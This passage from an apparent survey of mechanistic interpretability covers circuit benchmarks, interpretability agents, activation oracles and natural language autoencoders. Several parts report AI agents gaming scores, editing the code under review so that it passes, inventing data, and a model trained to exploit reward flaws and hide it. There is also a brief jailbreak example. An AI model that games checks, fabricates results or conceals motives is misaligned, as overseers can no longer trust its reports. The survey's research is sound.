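Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the *MIB* benchmark to compare the methods fairly on four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For a circuit of a given size, they patch everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains. They repeat this at sizes from 0.1 percent of the network to all of it, then report two scores, CPR, which is the average faithfulness across sizes (higher is better), and CMD, which is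 the average distance of faithfulness from 1 (lower is better).

Some of the CMD results are below. The two Llama columns lack exact patching because it takes too long on large models.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
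| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG applied to the model's inputs did best on average. Surprisingly, the approximations beat exact patching on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes more compute. They also point out that exact patching tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

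They also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified in advance, which gives a rare test with a known answer. They measured how often each method scored a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The rate was 81 percent for a version of EAP-IG that works on internal activations, 71 percent for the version in the table, and only 28 percent for exact patching, which is worse than chance. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour very well even when the method that found it often scores wrong connections above right ones.

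Later entrants improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores of several methods. Another team dropped connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others.

By September 2026, the top-scoring method on MIB was one that learns to rank all the model's parts. At each training step it draws a random number k, keeps the top k parts, patches the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

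But a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3 at half the sizes and 0 at the others has a CPR of 1.5, which beats the 1.0 of a circuit that matches the model at every size. CMD, where lower is better, gives them 1.5 and 0, so it ranks the matching circuit higher. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the largest sizes alone.

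Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add two tests. One removes the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The other checks that the removal leaves other tasks intact, since a circuit may include general-purpose parts that the model needs for everything. The circuits found by their method beat the released circuits of the top method on CPR, both on these tests and on CMD.

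It also deals with backup parts, which distort the results of any method that tests one part at a time. In the indirect-object circuit, the main name movers had an effect of only 0.14 when tested alone, because the backups took over. The backups had an effect of 0.74. Vaidyanathan and colleagues held randomly chosen later parts at their original values while patching, so that these parts could not compensate, and averaged the effects over many such choices. The main name movers then had an effect of 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

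### Why a good label may not explain what a part does

ACDC and its successors find which parts matter for a behaviour, but people still have to work out what each part contributes. Most automatic labels don't settle this, because they describe only the text that activates a part. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" would score perfectly in both cases.

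Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's labels identify neurons that the model uses. On prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", they took neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, swapped in activations from a prompt about a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Some of these failures were likely because single neurons rarely control an answer. But neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the failures were at least partly due to the labels.

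Conversely, a part can have a simple effect but no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words to do with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, which is hard to describe in terms of the preceding text, and its label scored only 60 percent on detection. They therefore wrote a second kind of label, based on the words that become more likely when a feature is strengthened. They scored it by whether text written with the feature strengthened made the label easier for another model to guess. Features that scored poorly on the first kind of label tended to do slightly better on the second. *From Input to Output* (2026) also scores the two kinds separately, and its agent reached 66.7 percent on effects, compared with 27.8 percent for a simpler method.

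A second part of MIB tests claims about function more directly, with swaps like the one in Geiger's adding network. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a 1 from the units column. If part of a model's activations holds that digit, replacing that part with its value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions trained to hold the carried digit passed this test 54 percent of the time, averaged over layers. The rate was 47 percent for selected neurons and 38 percent for selected sparse autoencoder features, even though such features had been much easier to label than neurons.

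## Can AI agents do interpretability research themselves?

AI agents can already carry out an interpretability study from hypothesis to written conclusion, and their explanations often come close to those of human researchers. They are less reliable at testing what they propose. Their ability is also hard to measure, because an agent can reach the right answer from memory or by guessing.

Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the forerunner of these systems, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), in 2024. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) write that MAIA went further than fixed labelling procedures because it designed its own experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

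### How an agent investigates a circuit

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that researchers had already located. A person gives it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the attention heads and neuron layers involved. The agent studies these components one at a time, starting from attention patterns and logit-lens readings on ten of the prompts. It then repeats four steps:

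1. Read the latest results.
2. State three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose the next experiments and give a reason for each. The agent can look up where a head attends, read activations with the logit lens, or patch in a component's output from another prompt.
4. Wait for a separate program to run the experiments and return the results.

The loop ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Claude then groups components that seem to do the same job, without running new experiments.

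The agent can also write its own prompts. For the indirect-object task, it wrote sentences about talking to someone instead of giving them something, sentences in which both people act, and sentences about companies instead of people. These variations help distinguish a head that tracks grammatical roles from one that responds only to giving or to personal names.

Other agents apply a similar loop to single features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. The system also searches for features worth explaining.

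### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits from earlier papers. Two were for identifying indirect objects, each in a different model. The others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects, and remembering which item is in which box. The smallest circuit had 8 heads and the largest had 64. Over three full analyses, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

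GPT-5 matched each explanation to the description in the original paper that fitted it best. A match counted as correct if both described the same component. On this measure, the agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones but did not match them consistently.

But a much simpler system did about as well. Haklay and colleagues ran a fixed set of experiments with the same tools, gave Claude all the results at once, and asked for an explanation in a single pass. So letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain. One reason may be that the scoring is lenient. The paper on comparing years sorts the components into only two groups, so a random match would be right half the time.

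Haklay and colleagues found deeper problems with using published papers as an answer key, including that some of the human answers were doubtful. One paper had called a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. That is far more often than chance would produce in a long passage, so the label has some basis, but it leaves out most of what the head does. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

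Claude had also memorised at least one of the papers. It listed the types of head in the indirect-object circuit, and the layer and number of individual heads, when asked what it knew about the circuit and without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, could recall the circuit too. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and it seldom used the paper's terms. Claude could sometimes guess the answer even when it showed no sign of knowing a paper. For the box task, it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one from the task alone.

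Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled data into Claude's experimental results to test how much it relied on its memory of the paper. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so Claude must have been using the results and not just reciting the paper. With less shuffled data, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible.

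### Testing a grouping by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's behaviour. For each pair, they swap the parameters that determine where the heads attend, and separately those that determine what the heads write. They measure how much each swap changes the model's next-word probabilities, then average the two results. A score of 0 means nothing changed.

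They then score the whole grouping. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for five of the six circuits.

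| Task | Random groups | Groups in the original paper | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Items in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human groupings beat the random ones on every task, which suggests the test measures something real, but none scored above 0.21 out of 1. The scores may be low because heads that researchers grouped together aren't fully interchangeable, or because a head is so closely adapted to its own layer that moving it disrupts the model anyway. The agent's results also varied widely from run to run. Its best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, higher than the human one, so researchers could use the test to choose among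 several runs.

The swap test measures only whether an agent groups the right heads together. An incorrect description of what those heads do doesn't change the score.

### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that avoids relying on memorised papers or doubtful human answers. It uses 84 small networks that other researchers made by converting short programs into networks, then retraining them so that their parameters look more natural. The job of each of the 163 components is known because the programs are known. The benchmark leaves out the networks for indirect objects because agents might remember that circuit.

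In one example, the network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One neuron layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer computes the fraction. The agent sees example inputs and outputs and a list of the network's components. It has to describe each component, assign it one of five role tags, and say what the whole network does.

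The HyVE agent first writes code to observe a component, then states a hypothesis, and then plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to a total of three attempts. For the layer that marks "x", a good test is to swap its activations between an "x" and another letter. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as if the letters themselves had been swapped.

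Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. People rated the test plans on a sample of 17 components.

| Model | Correct role tags | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Networks whose task it identified | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
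| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive compared with a simple baseline. An agent that always chose "mapper" would be right 44 percent of the time, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they were weaker at testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code failed almost half the time. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans were less sound. In one weak plan, an agent studying a network that flags spam words hypothesized that a layer combines information from earlier words, when the layer actually processes each word separately. The agent planned to disrupt the layer and see whether performance dropped. A drop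 would show that the layer matters, but not whether it uses earlier words.

An agent can also score well without doing the research. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. When HyVE itself skipped the tests, its tag accuracy with Claude fell only from 79 to 73 percent. A benchmark that scores only the final answer therefore cannot show whether an agent has tested its explanation.

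The researchers also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, using a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. Some of the components seem important but have little causal effect. Claude described eight of the ten correctly and two partly. Gemini got seven wrong, often because it treated information that was merely present in the activations as a cause of the answer. Gemini had given the best descriptions on the small networks, so doing well on those does not guarantee doing well on a real model.

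### When agents chase the score

Scoring causes a different problem for agents that label features. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent, which could test hypotheses, steer the model and revise its labels, and compared it with EleutherAI's fixed procedure on 27 features. The agent's labels scored 81.6 percent on average and the fixed procedure's 83.8 percent. Labels from human experts, who tested prompts and steered the model by hand, scored 67.6 percent.

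The experts' labels were more careful, but they scored lower as a result. One feature is active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The fixed procedure's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the expert label, which covered all three phrases, scored 59 percent. The qualifications in the expert label seem to have made the scoring model less accurate.

The agent optimized for its score. On one feature it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times, trying for a 2 percent gain. It rarely used its steering tool, because learning what a feature does to the output did not raise its score. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labeling a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, the fixed procedure would write and check that many labels for about $6,000. The extra money did not improve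 the scores, though Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's labels easier to read and sometimes more accurate.

### Results with stronger models

More capable models do better, but they still make basic mistakes in reading evidence. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the name of a concept and asked them to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in a Gemma 2 model. The agents wrote their own test sentences and checked how active each candidate feature was on them. The researchers then tested the chosen feature on texts the agent had not seen, and used it to steer the Gemma model.

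| | Overall | Rank among active features | Separates concept from other texts | Steers the model toward concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by experts | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |

The experts score 100 for rank by definition, because the scale compares other features with theirs. The gap in steering is more informative. The agents found features that are active on the right texts, but these had only about half as much effect on what the model wrote as the experts' features did.

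Some of the investigations were good. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, it found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the candidate on "copycat killer" (44.0) and "catalytic converter" (24.5). The candidate was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and found the experts' feature. But on another task, the same model designed a suitable experiment and then ignored the result, choosing a feature for Portuguese that had been more active on its English test sentence (4.5) than on its Portuguese one (3.8). Across the models, scores rose with general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models may well close some of the gap.

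Other researchers have tried to make agents more reliable by dividing up the work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The system draws on a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. The researchers gave it claims from 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and had human experts rate its experiments. It scored between 83 and 92 percent on data handling, design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 percent above Claude Code. It did worse on claims about safety, scoring 67 percent compared with 48 percent for Claude Code.

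Mechanist has also produced its own findings, including one about how models keep facts apart from people's beliefs. A model that knows where a football final will take place may name the wrong city once the prompt says that James believes it is elsewhere. It may also name the true city when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on James's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100 percent. Switching off random heads changed little.

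The system labeled these "belief heads". The results also fit a simpler explanation, that one head copies an answer from the prompt and the others recall a fact from training. A model that always copied would get every question about James right and most questions about the facts wrong, which is roughly what happened when the three heads were turned off. A test using conflicting statements that aren't presented as anyone's belief could help distinguish the two explanations. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and standards of evaluation, even though the system can run without human involvement.

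### Who checks the results?

Agents can produce studies faster than people can review them. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new data or another model. The researchers tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent replicated published work, ten in which an AI agent studied open questions, and ten sets of code written by human researchers.

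More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. Many of these failures were minor, such as a missing package or an error that the agent fixed a few lines later. Others undermined the conclusion. In one AI-written study, the agent said its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer. In another, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. The human projects had problems too, including missing code for experiments that a paper reported.

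Human experts went through the same checklists and found 87 failures. The checking agent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all of these are real, there were 138 failures in total, and the agent caught 86 percent of them while the experts caught 63 percent. The agent agreed with the experts on more than 80 percent of the checks, but on only about 45 percent when it could only read the paper or the code and not run anything. An expert took 2.2 hours per project on average. The agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

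These figures come from a small trial in which three of the paper's authors served as the experts, and only one of them reviewed each project. The experts also found 20 problems that the agent missed. In one case, a study reported a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when it came from a single translation task. The checking agent also had faults like those it was looking for, and in early runs it sometimes edited the code it was checking to make it pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues nearly eliminated this problem with stricter instructions.

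Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar behaviour in everyday research. Goodfire's agents invented data when they could not download the real dataset, presented weak results as meaningful, and accepted an accuracy of 100 percent that came from a bug. Experiments have no equivalent of the tests that show whether software works, so researchers rely on experience to judge when a result is too good to be true. Goodfire uses other agents as critics, sometimes built on a different model, and has the research agents work in notebooks that keep code, results and comments together so that people can follow what they did. In 2025, Goodfire expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved, but the later studies show that some have persisted.

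Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. Reviewing 100 agent-run studies at 2.2 hours each would take one person about five and a half working weeks. Goodfire considers a backlog of experiments less harmful than a backlog of software, because researchers can pursue related questions before reading every result. That is true of exploratory work, but a team has to check a result before acting on it, for example before using it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's team, which already uses agents to look for the components behind unwanted behaviour, is in this position.

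Chenhao Tan, a co-author of the study by Bai and colleagues, draws a similar conclusion in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the model. But Tan argues that automation will not advance the field unless it also covers some of the evaluation, and that nobody yet has the tools to check automated evaluators.

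Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford published in January 2026, suggests judging explanations by what happens when people act on them. In its example, a doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery. An agent investigates with the help of a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, and reports that the patient's age strongly influenced the advice. If the doctor objects, the agent changes the medical model's parameters and checks that the problem has gone. The agenda has no results yet. It sets out eight research questions, from forming hypotheses to making sure corrections last, and proposes testing the system on models with deliberately planted faults.

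A successful correction is good evidence for the explanation, but it does not prove it. The component the agent has found might respond to medical risk in general rather than age. Suppressing it would still make the model more willing to recommend surgery for older patients, but would also make it miss real dangers. Barez anticipates this and wants the agent to compare cases that separate the two explanations, such as young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few.

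The plan also uses the same activation-reading model both to guide the parameter change and to confirm that it worked. The change might then alter only what that model detects, without changing the medical decision. The agenda's tests on a wide range of patients are a better check because they measure the recommendations themselves.

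## Can models be trained to put internal activity into words?

Researchers can train models to describe activations or answer questions about them. These activation-to-text models can recover secrets that appear nowhere in the text, but their output also includes many made-up details.

The agents in the last section ran on general-purpose language models that were not trained for interpretability. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model specifically to interpret activations. Researchers don't know what most activations mean, so they can't label them by hand. Instead, they can train the model to predict behaviour from activations by comparing its predictions with what actually happens.

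### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. It trains a copy of a language model on examples that each contain activations, a question and an answer. The activations come from a conversation in which the original model is following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determines the answer, and the copy is trained to give that answer a high probability. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

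Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this design but trained on more varied tasks. Their oracles learn from LatentQA's questions, from yes-or-no questions (such as whether a review is positive), and from predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they receive. The last task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about a million examples took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

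The oracle receives the activations through placeholder tokens in its prompt. At each placeholder, the researchers scale one activation to the length of the placeholder's own activation, then add the two. For example, if the placeholder's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activation to be read is (0, 20), they shrink the second to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle read activations from different layers.

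One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. When a model was secretly following a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a black-box method that had the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is".

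The oracle always answers, even when it is uncertain. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think LatentQA's questions encourage guessing because many can't be answered from the activations. They wrote new questions by splitting a model's chain of thought in two and asking about the second half, choosing questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first half. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

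They also found that guesses can be caught easily by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On secret words, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. With the agreement rule, the oracle answered only 19.4 percent of the questions but got 94.3 percent of those right. In 100 questions, that means about 18 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty samples was the best guide to confidence in free-text answers. However, agreement can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

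A missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned oracle can fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activations led to it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (ICML 2026), Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce therefore force the information through a short list that people can inspect.

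The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts. For each token, it measures how strongly the activation expresses each concept and keeps only the 16 strongest. The decoder, an adapted copy of the model under study, receives those concepts and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to produce a list that is useful for many questions.

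To train the encoder and decoder together, the researchers cut passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The model under study (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the first two parts, and the encoder compresses its activations from the second. The decoder then predicts the third part without seeing the text of the first two, and training increases the probability it gives to the real tokens. Finally, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

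The decoder's predictions kept improving with more training. The concepts became more readable, as measured by how well a label predicts when a concept is active, until around 100 million tokens, when this levelled off. Nearly a third of the concepts had stopped being active by 72 million tokens, but the researchers revived them by adding a term to the training. The concepts were more readable than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text when there was little data, but autoencoders that used 50 features at a time overtook them with more data.

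On questions about the user's gender and age, which the researchers had left out of the decoder's training, it matched LatentQA from 36 million tokens onward, even though LatentQA reads the complete activations. Huang and colleagues then tested it on three kinds of hidden information:

- **Disguised requests.** They tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting them as part of a dream, and asked what the model was thinking about. The decoder recognised the harmful task in 50 percent of the dream cases, while LatentQA and asking Llama itself both stayed below 30 percent.
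- **Undisclosed hints.** They gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" to a question such as what the 9,973rd prime number is. Asked later whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder and LatentQA revealed the hint much more often.
- **Implanted concepts.** They repeated Anthropic's introspection test on Llama, with concepts such as "oceans". The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although its training had included no altered activations.

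The short list can reduce the decoder's performance. On another kind of disguised request, replacing the list with the full activations more than tripled the decoder's success. The version without the list was also the best at revealing hints.

The list lets researchers check a surprising answer. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is to protect the user, but in about half of the cases the decoder's answer was that Llama was worried about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But the label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests too. Checking whether it is active on requests that Llama accepts would help to settle this.

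A second example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes described Llama's internal activity as related to dates. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90 percent of these cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's method uses ordinary text in place of a list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is

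reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). An explanation that leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −(0.04 + 0.04) = −0.08, and one that leads to (1, 0) gets −(0.16 + 0.64) = −0.80. Training makes explanations like the first more likely, while the reconstructor learns to recover h from them more accurately.

This reward alone doesn't require readable text. In some early experiments, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries in which Claude describes what a model reading a passage might be thinking about. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

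The researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They reordered the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The reconstructor must therefore rely mostly on the text's meaning.

The researchers also edited explanations to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, reconstructed an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Since the edited text contained those words, the edit might simply have promoted them.

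Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't tell it to say anything in particular. However, the original behaviour was fragile and doesn't seem to recur when people use Claude through Anthropic's public interface.

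The hardest test of hidden information used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, an AI auditor found this motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent with other tools. But when the auditor could search the model's pretraining data, which described the flaws, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

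Researchers can't check directly whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. In one test of destructive coding, the explanations showed such suspicion in 16 percent of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. To test the measure indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect suspicion. Steering toward awareness of being tested raised the measured rate, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. The measure is useful for comparing situations, but the 16 percent figure doesn't mean Claude was suspicious 16 percent of the time.

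### Invented explanations

NLAs often make false claims about the text a model has just read. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of their claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

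The same explanations carried a lot of correct information. A language model that read only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Some unsupported claims may be accurate descriptions of the activation. For example, if a model is planning to write "rabbit" but the word hasn't appeared yet, a claim about rabbits could count as unsupported.

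Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that as reconstruction improved, the explanations became worse written and included more made-up content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude. Better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either case.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it might indicate to the reconstructor that the activation concerns an unusual surname ending in "-zell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing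 unrelated false ones, so training can reward claims that are false but close to the truth.

Anthropic's researchers reply that they use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then check them by other methods. They trust general themes more than names or quotations, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. Both kinds of claim were more often true, but the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, and people mostly use NLAs to learn about the model's thinking. The researchers also concede that they can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation.

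Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. Suppose that an activation could point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The explanation therefore doesn't improve the guess of a reconstructor that has to give one best answer, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the same explanation shows that the original pointed right. On three models, this method kept most of the useful information and slowed the growth of invented claims, though it still doesn't require claims to be true.

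### How to tell reading from guessing

An activation-to-text model can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the internal processing of the model whose activations it reads. It might reconstruct the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and answer from that text. Or it might answer using information from its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found evidence of both problems in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). On a standard set of factual questions, a LatentQA model given Llama's activations scored 64 percent, the same as plain Llama given only the text. The researchers then trained a model on biographies of fictional people and asked it questions about them, while the LatentQA model tried to read the answers from that model's activations. The table shows how often it succeeded.

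| Attribute | Facts that fit the person's name | The same facts, shuffled | Invented names and facts | Invented facts known only to the LatentQA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% | 12% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 0% | 23% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% | 26% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% | 28% |

The scores in the first column are high only because a name like Maria Silva makes some countries more likely than others. The last column is the most damaging because the model under study had learned none of these facts, so a reader that faithfully reported its internal activity would have scored zero.

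Better training seems to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues raised accuracy from about 5 percent to 14 percent on open models in their own version of the shuffled test, and reached 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle's training had not included the facts.

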